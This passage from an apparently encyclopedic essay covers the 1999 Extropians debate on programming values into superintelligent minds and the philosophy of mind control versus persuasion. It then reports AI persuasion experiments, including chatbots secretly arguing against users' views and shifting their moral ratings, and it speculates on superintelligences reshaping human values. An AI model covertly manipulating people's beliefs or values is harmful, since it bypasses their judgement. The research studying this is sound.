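# Posthuman mind control: the ethics of designing and altering the values of minds

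## The 1999 dispute and the ideas behind it

The phrase "posthuman mind control" refers to the ethical question of whether people may choose the values of a mind far more capable than their own, or change those values later, without thereby controlling it. Mind control here means setting or changing another mind's values or choices in ways that bypass its judgement. The phrase comes from the subject line of an argument on the Extropians email list in February and March 1999. Nick Bostrom, then a doctoral student at the London School of Economics, had circulated a document containing one sentence about programming morality into future minds. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had been writing about how to design an artificial intelligence, and Billy Brown, another list member, objected to the sentence. Philosophers have since pursued most of the questions that came up in the next two weeks.

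### Terms

Transhumanism is the view that the human species is still at an early stage, and that people should be free to use technology to live longer and extend their physical and mental capacities. Bostrom (2003), in *The Transhumanist FAQ*, adds that transhumanists value autonomy highly, so anyone may also decline such changes.

A posthuman is a being whose basic capacities go so far beyond those of any present human that it does not clearly count as human. It could be an artificial intelligence built from scratch or a person transformed by a long series of enhancements. The builder of an artificial intelligence chooses its values before it exists, while anyone who tampers with an enhanced person is changing an existing mind.

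Superintelligence, often shortened to "SI" in the 1999 messages, is a narrower term. In a draft he posted to the list, Bostrom (1998) defined it as any intellect that greatly outperforms the best human brains in practically every field, including wisdom and social skills. He left open whether such an intellect would be conscious.

An upload is a human mind running as software. *A History of Transhumanist Thought* (Bostrom, 2005) outlines how one could be made by scanning a particular brain in enough detail, reconstructing its network of neurons from the scan, and running it on a powerful computer. If this worked, memory and personality would carry over.

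The singularity is the point at which minds more capable than ours begin to drive events and prediction largely fails. The statistician I. J. Good gave the argument for it in 1965. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that surpassed people at every intellectual activity could design a better machine, which could then design an even better one. If Good was right, whoever sets the values of the first such machine may get only one attempt.

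### The list and its creed

Max More and Tom Morrow published the first issue of *Extropy* magazine in 1988 and founded the Extropy Institute in 1992. The institute ran conferences, but its mailing list probably mattered more. Bostrom later said the quality of such lists varied, "putting it mildly", but he thought the best exchanges were well ahead of anything in print. In September 1998 the novelist Vernor Vinge, who had popularised the idea of the singularity, debated it on the institute's list with Finney, Hanson and colleagues (1998). One of the opening posts was about whether humans could understand posthumans at all.

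The members had a written creed, *The Extropian Principles* (More, 1998), which set out seven principles. The sixth, self-direction, holds that Extropians decide for themselves whether and how to change, and that they owe others the same freedom, which More spelled out as "rational discussion not coercion or manipulation". Those who wish to improve other people may use only voluntary means. Michael Lorrey, a frequent contributor, put this more bluntly during the 1999 argument. He wrote that the "Prime Directive of Extropy" is that all individuals should be free to learn, experience and change as they see fit (Lorrey, 1999).

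On this list, accusing someone of mind control meant accusing them of breaking the group's own rules. But More had written about persons who already have lives, purposes and values, and he gave no rule for a being whose purposes somebody still has to choose.

### The draft sentence and Brown's two objections

The document was a list of frequently asked questions about transhumanism. Bostrom (1998) had started it as a joint project in *Let's work on the FAQ!*, with 28 preliminary questions. On 20 February 1999 he announced the result, which had more than 15,000 words and at least 50 contributors. Bostrom (1999) told the mailing list in *The FAQ is completed!* that when opponents had a good point, transhumanists should take it into their own thinking and be grateful.

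The disputed sentence proposed that builders could make the new minds safe by programming in tolerance and respect for human well-being as core elements of an "inviolable moral code". Yudkowsky asked for a caveat saying that some people thought this would be "a hideous mistake" as a matter of programming, and that some also questioned its morality. He counted Brown among these people and guessed that the roboticist Hans Moravec was another. Bostrom replied on 21 February 1999 that Moravec held the opposite view. In his book *Robot*, Moravec wanted laws requiring robots to be "securely nice in the first place", and he thought people could build them to enjoy serving humankind.

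Bostrom and Yudkowsky had already disagreed about a related question in December 1998, when Bostrom doubted that a superintelligence would necessarily be moral, since some very intelligent humans are also very wicked. Anyone who shares that doubt has a reason to build moral values into a superintelligence deliberately.

Brown joined in on 23 February. Brown (1999), in *RE: FAQ Additions*, announced "two fatal criticisms" of the sentence.

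His first criticism was that the proposal is mind control, which he could see no way to justify. He wrote that posthumans are by definition fully sentient, and that programming them to follow a preordained moral code is no different from doing the same to our own children or to each other.

Brown's complaint depends heavily on the premise about sentience, which Bostrom's 1998 definition of superintelligence does not establish. If a superintelligence could lack consciousness, the complaint applies only to those that have it. The comparison is also questionable, because Brown treated children and fellow adults as a single case.

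Brown's second criticism was a practical one, that the code would fail in the long run. People can program non-sentient machines to obey them. But Brown thought nobody would expect a permanent prohibition of this kind to work on humans, so there was even less reason to expect it to work on a whole society of superintelligent beings able to modify themselves.

These objections are in tension. The moral complaint is most serious if the code holds forever, but in that case the practical one is false. If the code wears off, the control is temporary and the moral complaint loses some of its force. Brown needed only one objection to reject the sentence, and he proposed a weaker measure in its place. The builders should give the first such entities a thorough understanding of, and respect for, existing human moral codes, which would at least make them think before adopting some wholly alien outlook.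 He saw no moral or practical basis for anything stronger.

### Where the participants stood

Bostrom defended the substance of the draft. He saw giving a new mind human-friendly values as a choice among possible minds, which coerced nobody. He argued in his first reply to Brown, on 23 February 1999, that no person yet exists whose rights the choice could violate.

Yudkowsky wanted the mind to find its own goals. Yudkowsky (1999) argued on the same day that nobody knows that morality is arbitrary, and that a capable mind would look for the right answer whatever goals it started with. He asked Bostrom to at least leave out any safeguards against changing those goals. Later he maintained that an AI could operate with no initial goals. He made his moral case in a message of 25 February 1999, where he defined freedom as the ability to make choices based on knowledge. He argued that anyone who,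 for their own benefit, stops an AI from making such choices is doing the moral equivalent of a government ruling that every child needs a "loyalty implant", a device that would make the child loyal to whoever installed it.

Lorrey thought that a creator may build whatever mind he pleases, but owes it to his neighbours to include at least a minimal set of rules. Lorrey (1999) agreed that a government would violate existing people's rights by forcing loyalty implants on them, but he considered that different from designing a new mind. He based this argument on the rights of the creator and the neighbours, without mentioning what the created mind might want. He also had a practical worry about Yudkowsky's plan, and asked on 23 February 1999 how many people such minds would destroy while relearning what humans had taken a long time, and many lives, to learn.

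A contributor who signed himself den Otter saw no moral obstacle, pointing out that society already programs its children to keep them from crime and that everyone accepts this. He objected to building separate superintelligences at all, because such minds might understand people without respecting human morals. Den Otter (1999) put personal survival above every other aim and wanted work on uploading instead, so that the first superintelligences would be "us".

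### A partial settlement

In a message of 24 February 1999, Bostrom conceded that the words "inviolable moral code" might suggest a coercion he did not intend. He had meant that the mind should be able to think about morality and even change its fundamental values, but he expected that it would not want to change them. He was "almost tempted" to define a fundamental value as a preference that its holder would not want to change. That definition would settle by wording alone whether such values last. It is safer to define a fundamental value as something that a mind wants for its own sake and uses to judge its other aims, and to leave open whether the mind would keep it.

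That satisfied Brown for the moment. He replied on 24 February 1999 that the trouble had been the word "inviolable". He now thought it reasonable to give high priority to a few core ideas, such as not killing people without a very pressing reason, though he saw dangers in being overambitious. He proposed a second wording, in which the new minds would understand and respect those human moral codes "that emphasize respect and toleration of others".

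Bostrom did not accept this, and wrote later that day, in February 1999, that "Understanding is not enough; the will must also be there". A scholar can know a dead religion thoroughly and feel no pull towards its commandments, and a superintelligence might know human morality in the same way. Brown's wording did include respect, so they were closer than Bostrom implied, but one can respect a moral code, think it over and still decline to follow it. Bostrom wanted the mind to care about human rights as most parents care about their children's welfare. For machines short of superintelligence, such as household robots, he went further and suggested instincts that would make certain harmful actions impossible. This was much closer to the prohibition Brown had first complained about, although Brown did not object to it for machines that were not going to become people.

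Bostrom also proposed to Yudkowsky that the minds start with respect for human rights as a default value and later, once they were intelligent enough to avoid stupid mistakes, become "autopotent", with full control over their own internal structure and motivations. Yudkowsky answered on 24 February 1999 that he would be happy with this as an outcome of the debate. He would have been happier still if the builders gave the mind knowledge and reasons instead of start-up goals, because he feared that start-up goals would clash with the ones it worked out for itself.

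The agreement with Brown lasted about a day. On 25 February 1999, Brown wrote that Bostrom's remark about the will had exposed "the root of our disagreement", which was how anyone could ensure that the mind kept to its moral directives. He doubted that anyone could, so he saw no advantage in Bostrom's plan over explaining human moral thinking to the posthumans and letting them decide for themselves. Bostrom was pleased, and replied that evening that they had now narrowed the matter down to "an implementation issue".

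This was too optimistic. Yudkowsky had sent his comparison with loyalty implants only a few hours earlier, and the moral question was still open. When Lorrey argued that extropian principles forbid altering existing beings against their will but permit designing new ones, Brown himself called the point "interesting, and rather disturbing" and reserved judgement (Brown, 25 February 1999). Bostrom sided with Lorrey, within limits. In *Transhumanist medical ethics?*, Bostrom (1999) held that it would usually be wrong to deliberately create a being condemned to great suffering and unable to end its own life.

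Brown's view ended up closer to Yudkowsky's. On 26 February 1999, Brown argued that if posthumans adopted a morality that people dislike, it would be because human values naturally led there, and that people had no right to expect more. On 1 March he recommended making such a mind sane and giving it all the facts, and he thought it would then make better moral judgements than humans can (Brown, 1999). By then Bostrom and Yudkowsky were arguing about whether anyone has fundamental values in Bostrom's sense (Yudkowsky, 2 March 1999).

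Version 2.1 of the FAQ took Bostrom's position. Answering whether superintelligent machines would threaten ordinary humans, Bostrom writes that a superintelligence should have "friendliness to humans as its top goal", and he proposes no inviolable code. The draft had said only that builders could give a machine humane inclinations, but in version 2.1 whoever creates such a powerful being is obliged to do so. Before running the program, its creators must also make a strong case that launching it is safer than the alternatives. Bostrom lists Yudkowsky's *Creating Friendly AI* as further reading. He leaves out Yudkowsky's caveat about morality and does not reply to Brown's first objection in this answer, even though he writes elsewhere in the FAQ that posthuman persons could have at least the moral status of humans.

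### Five questions

Brown's first message raised several questions in a few lines, and the later messages shift between them. Answering one does not necessarily answer the others. For example, a value might last forever and still have been wrong to install.

1. What is mind control? Brown applied the term to programming a moral code, and den Otter replied that child-rearing is programming too. Both needed an account of how control differs from teaching and persuasion.

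2. Is it possible? Brown doubted that humans could control a superintelligence. Whether a superintelligence could reshape the values of humans is a separate matter.

3. Is initial design wrong? Initial design means choosing the values of a mind that does not yet exist. Bostrom and Lorrey thought it permissible within limits, and Yudkowsky compared one form of it to the loyalty implant.

4. Do designed values last? Bostrom expected a mind to keep its fundamental values because it would not want to lose them. Brown expected them to drift.

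5. When is alteration permissible? Alteration means changing the values of a mind that already exists. The participants who addressed it condemned doing this to people against their will, which leaves the cases where the person agrees to the change, or would agree if they understood it.

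## What separates mind control from persuasion and teaching

Den Otter's comparison with child-rearing has some merit, because parents and teachers change what children want and believe, often before they are old enough to object. Yet few people would call ordinary schooling mind control, and a definition has to account for that. It also has to cover drugs, electrodes and software edits, which can change a mind without giving it any information.

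### Freedom as a chain

One can use Yudkowsky's account of freedom to sort influences by what they damage. In his account, free people gain knowledge by examining reality, make choices based on that knowledge, and act on those choices. A government can disrupt any of these steps. If it jails a woman, she can no longer act on her choices. If it only threatens to jail her, she can still act, but she bases her choices on avoiding punishment instead of on what she thinks she ought to do. If it bans certain facts, she decides using only the information the government wants her to have.

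Yudkowsky's examples were all about governments. The table below extends his account to other kinds of influence.

| Influence | Example | Link it breaks |
|---|---|---|
| Rational persuasion | Showing someone the evidence that a medicine works | None |
| Teaching | Showing a pupil how to do a sum and check the answer | None, if the pupil can test what the teacher says |
| Censorship and deception | Banning a newspaper, or lying about a car's history | Reality to knowledge |
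| Manipulation | Making someone feel guilty so that they agree to a bad plan | Usually knowledge to choice |
| Threats | Demanding money at gunpoint | Knowledge to choice |
| Imprisonment | Locking someone in a cell | Choice to action |
| Direct intervention in a brain or in code | Stimulating neurons, or editing a program's goals | Any of them, depending on what it changes |

This account also covers threats, which are not mind control. A robber takes away some of the victim's freedom but does not impair her judgement. She hands over her wallet because she correctly concludes that this is her best option, and she would keep it if she noticed that the gun was a toy.

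Teaching doesn't fit the table neatly. Parents use praise and scolding to teach small children not to hit each other, long before the children can understand the reasons. Den Otter's comparison is fair for those years. But most parents later explain the rule, and the child eventually becomes able to question it and even drop it. A sect that punishes its children for asking questions is doing something different, even if it starts the same way.

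The chain leaves out values. Suppose an implant changes what a man wants and nothing else. He still learns about the world accurately, chooses what best serves his new aims, and acts on his choices. Yudkowsky could reply that the implant breaks the second link, because he counted what people think they ought to do as part of their knowledge. That reply works if there are moral facts to know, and in 1999 he thought there might be. Anyone who thinks fundamental values are not a kind of knowledge has to add them to the chain separately, along with the reflection by which people revise them.

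### Four difficult cases

A mathematician who understands a proof cannot reject its conclusion, but nobody has controlled her. If the proof had contained an error, she could have found it. Similarly, a person who hears an argument with true premises and valid steps, so clear that nobody could have rejected it, has no real option of disagreeing, but that alone does not mean she was controlled.

A problem arises if the speaker could have produced an equally irresistible argument for the opposite conclusion. The woman's belief then depends on what the speaker wanted her to believe, and it is only luck that this was true. This breaks Yudkowsky's first link even though she has heard nothing false. She also cannot detect the problem by studying the argument, because it depends on what the speaker would have argued if they had wanted her to believe the opposite. Douglas and Forsberg (2021), in *Three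 Rationales for a Legal Right to Mental Integrity*, doubt that giving someone a persuasive argument infringes their mental integrity, even without consent. This seems right for arguments between people of similar ability, who can usually find the flaws in each other's reasoning.

A speaker can mislead people by choosing which true facts to tell them. Suppose a seller tells a buyer that a car has a new engine, new tyres and a careful previous owner. These claims are true, but the seller omits that the car spent a month under water. All speakers leave things out, including teachers, but a good teacher's selection brings pupils closer to the truth, while the seller's supports a conclusion that the full facts would not. This is better called manipulation than mind control, because the buyer's judgement still works and a look under the carpets would expose the deception. If the seller controlled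 everything the buyer could ever see, hear or read, the buyer would lose that protection, and the seller would have almost as much control over the buyer's beliefs as an electrode could give.

A woman might secretly give a colleague a drug that makes him calmer and more open to reasons. He would then listen better, learn more and choose based on what he learned. Yudkowsky's account gives no reason to object to this, but most people would still think the colleague has a legitimate complaint.

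*An Intuitive, Abductive Argument for a Right against Mental Interference* (Douglas 2024) bases its case for such a right on a similar example. Lucien is a little gloomy and refuses to see a counsellor. While he sleeps, his housemate puts electrodes on his head and runs a small current through the mood centres of his brain. This lifts his mood for a week and has no other effects. Douglas thinks the housemate has wronged Lucien, and that this is only partly because Lucien had no chance to refuse. A stranger who compliments someone's outfit also changes that person's mental state without asking, but doesn't wrong them.

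Douglas and Forsberg compare a barista who slips a mild antidepressant into a customer's coffee with one who slips in a mild asthma drug. The two drugs intrude on the body to about the same extent, but slipping someone the antidepressant seems to them a more serious wrong, or at least a different one.

Both arguments rely on intuition, so they will not persuade a reader who sees nothing wrong with cheering Lucien up. For readers who do think it wrong, the examples show that people can wrongfully interfere with a mind without making it less free in Yudkowsky's sense. But this is not yet control, because the housemate has not decided anything for Lucien. It would be different if she had cheered him up to make him more likely to sign a contract.

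Side effects make this line hard to draw. In *Thomas Douglas's "Protecting Minds"* (2026), a short piece on his later book, Douglas imagines someone whose gloom has lifted and who then develops a passion for model trains. He is unsure whether the size of the original interference depends partly on how important the new passion is.

Koivuniemi and Otto (2014), in *When "altering brain function" becomes "mind control"*, make intention part of the definition of mind control. Their definition is for deep brain stimulation, in which surgeons implant electrodes to treat illnesses such as depression. They count stimulation as mind control if it changes the patient's behaviour, the patient has not consented to that change, and whoever controls the device meant to produce it. They apply this to an epileptic patient whom the physiologist José Delgado and two colleagues stimulated. Within 30 seconds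 the reserved patient became friendly and euphoric, made jokes and sang loudly. The effect was accidental the first time, but the researchers saw it after three separate sessions, and there is no record that the patient wanted it. Koivuniemi and Otto conclude that the repetition was mind control, although the motive was curiosity rather than malice.

They are right that mind control doesn't require malice. But their definition depends only on behaviour, which leads to odd results. Electrical stimulation can stop a severe hand tremor, and a surgeon who did this without consent would be practising mind control by their criteria, even though only the steadiness of the patient's hands changed. A surgeon who implanted a new loyalty that never affected the patient's behaviour would not be practising mind control. They chose behaviour because clinicians have no other way to see what the electrodes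 do, but this is too narrow for the ethics of values.

Douglas contrasts two ways of getting someone to believe that it will soon rain. Telling her truthfully that meteorologists forecast rain influences her mind without interfering with it, while stimulating the neural circuits that underlie the belief clearly interferes. Now suppose that she was about to look out of the window and would have formed the belief anyway when she saw the clouds. In that case, the stimulation only gave her the belief a few seconds sooner.

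Even so, she now believes in rain without having seen any sign of it. She could not say why she believes it, and if the editor had made a mistake, she would believe it just as firmly under a clear sky. A cleverer editor could avoid most of this objection by working out what she would have concluded, installing only that belief, and adding the memory of the clouds. Her belief would then depend on her own way of reasoning, but only because the editor chose to respect it, and she would have no protection if the editor stopped.

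### Would the controlled mind notice?

Asking a mind whether it feels controlled may not resolve these puzzles. Lorrey argued in February 1999 that an AI would not feel controlled by hardwired moral directives. He cited "well publicized experiments" in which electrical impulses to the brain made people do something, such as scratch themselves. "In every case", he wrote in a passage that Brown quoted in his reply, the subjects said that they had decided to move and gave good reasons for it. Lorrey inferred that an AI would treat its directives as part of itself, regard an attempt to remove them as mind control, and defend itself. Brown answered that this was "the intelligent way to set up a mind control system".

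Lorrey did not name the experiments, but Clark (1998) had already told the list about one that fits. *Mind control 1965*, posted in October 1998, describes a patient of Delgado's who turned his head whenever the current came on and always had an explanation. Delgado reports in *Physical Control of the Mind* that he stimulated this patient six times on two different days. The patient turned his head and slowly moved his body as if searching for something, and he considered the movement spontaneous. When Delgado asked what he was doing, he gave answers such as "I am looking for my slippers" and "I heard a noise".

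Delgado interpreted this more cautiously than Lorrey. He could not tell whether the current had caused a movement that the patient then tried to justify, or a hallucination that gave the patient a reason to look around. If it was a hallucination, the patient was right about why he moved, and the current had changed what he perceived.

Another of Delgado's patients contradicts "in every case", because he knew that his movement was involuntary. Stimulation of his left parietal cortex, towards the back of the brain, closed his right hand into a fist. When Delgado warned him of the next pulse and asked him to keep his fingers straight, he could not, and remarked, "I guess, Doctor, that your electricity is stronger than my will." The neurosurgeon Wilder Penfield heard similar reports from awake epilepsy patients whose brains he stimulated before operating. The textbook chapter *Brain Stimulation*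 quotes one of his patients as saying "my leg moved itself".

Whether patients regard a movement caused by electrical brain stimulation as their own seems to depend largely on which area is stimulated. According to the review *From Freedom From to Freedom To*, stimulating the supplementary motor area can produce an urge to move, or a movement that patients regard as their own, whereas stimulating the primary motor cortex can produce movements that seem to come from outside.

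*Movement Intention After Parietal Cortex Stimulation in Humans* (Desmurget, Reilly and colleagues, 2009) separated the feeling from the movement more sharply, by stimulating the brains of seven patients during awake surgery. Current in the right inferior parietal region produced a strong intention and desire to move. A 76-year-old man said he had not moved but had "a desire to roll my tongue in my mouth", as Discover magazine reported. With stronger current, patients believed that they had moved although their muscles showed no activity. When the premotor cortex was stimulated, patients' limbs moved visibly without their knowing it, according to the summary in *Time synchronization between parietal–frontocentral connectivity with MRCP and gait*, a later study of stroke patients.

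*Direct electrical stimulation of the premotor cortex shuts down awareness* describes a further experiment, in which surgical patients had to report whether they were carrying out a hand movement correctly. Premotor stimulation stopped the hand completely, but in eight of nine trials the patients still reported that they were doing the task. When the researchers stimulated a neighbouring area that processes touch, the hand also stopped, and the patients noticed every time.

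Not every attempt to produce such effects has worked. *Illusory Sensation of Movement Induced by Repetitive Transcranial Magnetic Stimulation* reports that stimulating the parietal cortex through the skull with magnetic pulses produced no sensation of movement. The study mostly targeted a different spot from Desmurget and colleagues, used much shorter bursts, and asked about a sensation of moving instead of an urge to move, so its result does not refute the surgical findings.

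The experiments support a weaker claim than Lorrey's. A person can mistake an outside cause for their own decision, but often does not. The experiments also concerned movements and urges that lasted seconds, and none of them installed a moral value. A lifelong directive might be harder to notice than a pulse of current, since its bearer would have no earlier state to compare it with, but the bearer would also have much longer to discover it. A list member who signed as KPJ suggested that a thinking being would "re-compute its personality" on learning that someone had controlled it, as people do, and pointed to an android in the film *Blade Runner* who changes her life after such a discovery.

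If someone can control a mind without its noticing, its sincere report that it feels free is weak evidence that it is free. Feeling controlled is not reliable evidence of control either. Koivuniemi and Otto mention an analysis of online accounts by people who believed that organisations were controlling their thoughts with implants or "frequency weapons", which interpreted the accounts as signs of a delusional disorder. To find out whether control has taken place, one has to look at how the value or choice came about and what could have prevented it.

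Clark instead thought that the patient in the slippers case was free, because he really did want his slippers and was doing what he wanted, even though he did not know why he wanted them. Clark had a point, since nobody knows where all their wants come from. But if doing what one wants were enough for freedom, then the most thorough kind of control, which changes the wants themselves, would not count as control. Lorrey came close to accepting this when he wrote that free will has more to do with how people rationalise what they do.

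### Whether the means matter

In an Oxford seminar, the philosopher Neil Levy defended what he calls the parity principle, which holds that the moral status of an intervention in someone's mind depends on how it affects the person, not on the means used, such as an electrode or a conversation.

Levy first reached this view through the extended mind thesis, the claim that mental states can extend beyond the skull into things such as notebooks. In *Rethinking neuroethics in the light of the extended mind thesis*, he argues that if this is true, an intervention is not especially worrying merely because it happens inside the head. The strong version of his principle, which the blog Philosophical Disquisitions (2018) quotes from his book *Neuroethics*, is that changes to the external props of thinking are ethically on a par with changes to the brain, other things being equal. In a talk described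 in Philosophy Etc's *Extended Mind-Control* (2006), he suggested that closing libraries is equivalent to damaging people's minds, because it literally shrinks those minds.

The strong version depends on the extended mind thesis, which many philosophers reject. *Neuroethics and the Ethical Parity Principle* (2014) rejects the strong version and substantially modifies a weaker one that Levy also offered. But the claim Levy defended in Oxford does not depend on the thesis. Even if the mind is entirely inside the skull, people might damage it as much from the outside as from the inside.

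The legal scholars Jan Christoph Bublitz and Reinhard Merkel disagree with Levy. They distinguish direct interventions, such as drugs and brain stimulation, from indirect ones, such as speech, which people perceive and then process psychologically. According to Levy's summary, they object that direct interventions bypass a person's psychological capacities, so the person has less control over the resulting states and those states reflect less of who the person really is. A person can't reject a drug already in the bloodstream the way they can reject a bad argument.

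Levy replied that indirect influences can destroy just as much control as direct ones, and that some direct influences are harmless. He added that indirect interventions currently threaten people's autonomy far more often and more deeply, so the distinction fails even as a rule of thumb. The philosopher Jesper Ryberg makes a similar point in *The right to mental integrity in the age of neurotechnology*, writing that it is sometimes true that people can control indirect influences, "but quite often it is not".

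Bublitz and Merkel's own examples weaken the distinction. The interferences they think the law should address include a restaurant that spikes drinks to increase appetite, an implanted electrode that secretly modulates brain activity, and an online store that uses subliminal images. The images reach the brain through the eyes, as a written argument does, but shoppers have no chance to assess them.

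*The right to mental integrity in the age of neurotechnology* concludes that an interference need not be direct to infringe a person's right to mental integrity under the European Convention on Human Rights, although directness may affect whether a state can justify it. The article notes that spoken threats of violence can infringe the right. The European Court of Human Rights has also found that defamatory statements and sexual photographs in the media harmed a person's psychological integrity.

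Levy is right, then, that how an influence reaches the mind is a poor guide, but the means may still matter. In the rain case, the report and the electrode produce the same belief, but only the woman who heard the report can drop it when she learns that the forecast has changed. Levy could answer that this difference is also an effect on the person, and he can always say so if he defines "effect" broadly enough. He and his critics would then disagree mostly about whether to call such differences means or effects. Their disagreement is substantive only in cases like Lucien's, where the effect is mild and pleasant and any wrong must lie in how the housemate produced it.

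In *Protecting Minds* (2026), Douglas offers a test that fits these cases better than directness does. He asks whether the process that changed someone's mind was sensitive to the reasons for or against the change. Brain stimulation without consent fails this test. So do some psychological influences, such as subliminal images and loot boxes in computer games, which sell players random prizes and condition them to keep buying. He calls such influence mental interference and treats it as a separate category from manipulation, coercion and persuasion.

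### Manipulation and secrecy

Manipulation can happen in full view of its target. Suppose a father sulks every December until his grown-up daughter agrees to cancel her plans. She knows exactly what he is doing and resents it, but she gives in because the guilt is unbearable. Many people would define manipulation as influence that the target does not notice. That definition covers the car seller and the subliminal image, and it explains why a victim who finds out feels used, but it leaves out the father.

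Secrecy is not sufficient for manipulation either. A teacher who gives a class a puzzle without mentioning that it is an algebra lesson has not manipulated her pupils, because they would learn the same algebra if she told them.

Some manipulation depends on staying hidden. The seller's trick fails once the buyer hears about the flood, but the teacher's puzzle still works when the pupils learn its purpose. The sulking father relies instead on his daughter's inability to weigh his disappointment sensibly. Manipulation is therefore influence that works by staying hidden or by exploiting weaknesses in someone's reasoning.

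Under Robert Noggle's theory, as Douglas explains it, one person manipulates another only by causing a mental state that is false, irrational or otherwise open to criticism. On this view, the father manipulates his daughter if he makes her feel more guilt than the situation deserves. But a neuroscientist who secretly installs only true and reasonable beliefs may not be manipulating anyone. Douglas takes this as a reason to distinguish mental interference from manipulation, since the neuroscientist plainly does something wrong.

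*The right to mental integrity in the age of neurotechnology* quotes a United Nations special rapporteur who draws a similar line between modification, which bypasses psychological processes and alters biological function directly, and manipulation, which "engages and controls psychological processes". This distinction helps distinguish drugging someone from lying to them, but it doesn't establish how much control is too much. A speaker with an irresistible argument for any conclusion would count as manipulating the hearer, but would leave the hearer as helpless as a drug would.

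### The working definition

Mind control sets or changes a mind's values or choices by bypassing its judgement. A method bypasses someone's judgement if it would have produced the change even if there had been good reasons against it, and if the person's own thinking had no real chance of stopping it.

Electrodes and edits to code usually meet this condition. Strong enough conditioning also meets it, and an argument would too if the speaker could have argued just as convincingly for the opposite. Threats do not meet it, because they work through the victim's judgement. Ordinary lies and selective truths count as manipulation because they leave the target some chance of checking. They become mind control only as that chance disappears, so the boundary between the two is a matter of degree.

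The definition is narrower than Douglas's mental interference because it covers only values and choices, so lifting Lucien's mood may wrong him without controlling him. The definition does not require that the person feels controlled, that the change does harm, or that whoever makes it is malicious. If someone understands a change to her own values and asks for it, the change does not bypass her judgement, although it may be hard to tell how well she understood it.

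The definition does not settle Brown's original complaint, because a mind that does not exist yet has no judgement to bypass. People still disagree about whether choosing such a mind's values can be mind control.

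## Whether a more capable mind could reshape another's values

Brown doubted that people could control a superintelligence, but a superintelligence might be able to control people, for its own ends or its owner's. It could try to talk them into new values or intervene in their brains, and if they had become uploads, it could edit their software. Researchers have measured AI persuasion in large experiments. The nearest evidence on altering brains and uploads comes from surgical patients, mice and language models, and is much less direct.

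### How wide a gap?

In a September 1998 debate about the singularity with Vinge and others, Hal Finney discussed the idea that a posthuman would be to a human as a human is to an insect. He thought the analogy proved less than people supposed. A butterfly doesn't understand people, but it often does well by treating them as large animals to avoid. Humans might likewise predict a few simple things about posthumans without following their thoughts.

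Vinge expected the difference between superhuman and human intelligence to resemble the one between a human and a chimpanzee, or perhaps a goldfish. Lorrey thought it would look smaller to people who were improving themselves at the same time, because their understanding would grow too. Damien Sullivan argued that companies and markets already do things too complex for any one person to grasp, so in that sense superhuman intelligence had arrived long ago. Mitchell Porter mocked the lack of evidence by flipping a coin to settle the open questions.

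Comparisons between humans and animals have mostly been used to ask whether a lesser mind could understand a greater one. For mind control, it matters more whether the greater mind could change the lesser one, and the comparisons give little reason to think it could do so by talking. People are far more intelligent than goldfish but cannot argue them into anything, and they control animals with fences, food, drugs and selective breeding. Humans are easier to persuade than goldfish because they understand language, but a mind far more intelligent than a human's need not be more persuasive to the same degree.

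### Talk

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four persuasion experiments, with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people as the targets of persuasion. In the first, participants rated their agreement with a position on UK policy from 0 to 100, had a text conversation with an AI or a human who tried to raise that rating, and then rated their agreement again. A control group chatted with an AI about something non-political. The persuasion conversations lasted a median of 14 minutes.

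The human persuaders included ordinary crowd workers, the best performers from a persuasion tournament with 1,154 entrants, and 56 debaters who had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. The debaters chose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research, and could win up to £1,000. A later experiment used professional canvassers from a British fundraising firm.

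| Human persuaders | Their effect, in points above the control group | AI's lead over them, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Crowd workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best tournament performers | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

Hackenburg and colleagues then let 43 of the debaters spend two four-hour sessions studying the AI that had beaten them. This narrowed the AI's lead to 4.1 points. The AI did no better than these coached debaters when it had to write at human speed and length, taking a minute and a half to write about 55 words. Normally it wrote 294 words per message in under a second.

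The restriction also cut the number of checkable factual claims from about 37 to 12 per conversation. Across all groups, the number of claims predicted persuasion closely, and better than the number of accurate claims did. Participants could hardly tell which claims were false. The AI apparently won by supplying more material in the time available, and nothing in the results suggests that it had found a phrase or argument people could not resist.

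The AI also raised more money than canvassers whose firm had raised funds for Save the Children for years. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity. The AI increased the average gift by 21 pence over the control group, compared with 7 pence for the canvassers.

Most of the change in opinion wore off. Five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the researchers could no longer detect the human persuaders' effect. Neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation decision about four and a half months after the conversation. The effect also faded in earlier experiments on political persuasion, where about half remained after a month in Britain and a third in the United States, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Studies show AI chatbots can influence voters* (2025).

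These participants had agreed to sit through an argument, whereas Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, studied people using a chatbot for their own purposes. They randomly assigned 3,160 people to a chatbot that secretly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up, an ordinary chatbot, or an ordinary chatbot followed by one openly persuasive conversation. Eight weeks of secret persuasion moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, while the single open conversation moved them by 0.36. On a yes-or-no question about the policy, the shifts were 1 and 21 percentage points.

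Part of the difference may be exposure, since someone who rarely discusses economic policy would have met few of the chatbot's arguments. Hidden persuasion may therefore achieve very little when the persuader has to wait for the subject to come up, but the result doesn't show that it is weak in every setting.

### Opinions and values

A woman who wants children to be safe might change her mind about a speed limit after seeing accident figures, but she would still value their safety. The AI that raised money for Save the Children did much the same by telling people, most of whom presumably cared about children already, what their donations would achieve.

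Facts also account for most of AI's success in talking people out of conspiracy theories. *Just the Facts* (2026) reports that the effect dropped sharply when the AI had to persuade without evidence or reasoned counterarguments. Telling participants beforehand that the AI would try to persuade them did not detectably weaken the effect. But if persuasion depends mainly on facts, even a brilliant persuader might not change people's fundamental values. Evidence can convince someone that a policy fails to protect children much more easily than it can stop them caring whether children are protected.

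Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) came closer to measuring a durable change in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*. They asked 53 people in Hong Kong to rate the immorality of various acts, such as a manager promoting a relative who performs poorly, on a nine-point scale. Each participant then discussed four of the cases with a chatbot instructed to shift their ratings, and four with one that avoided moral questions. The first chatbot argued for leniency if the participant had rated an act above the midpoint of five, and for strictness if they had rated it below.

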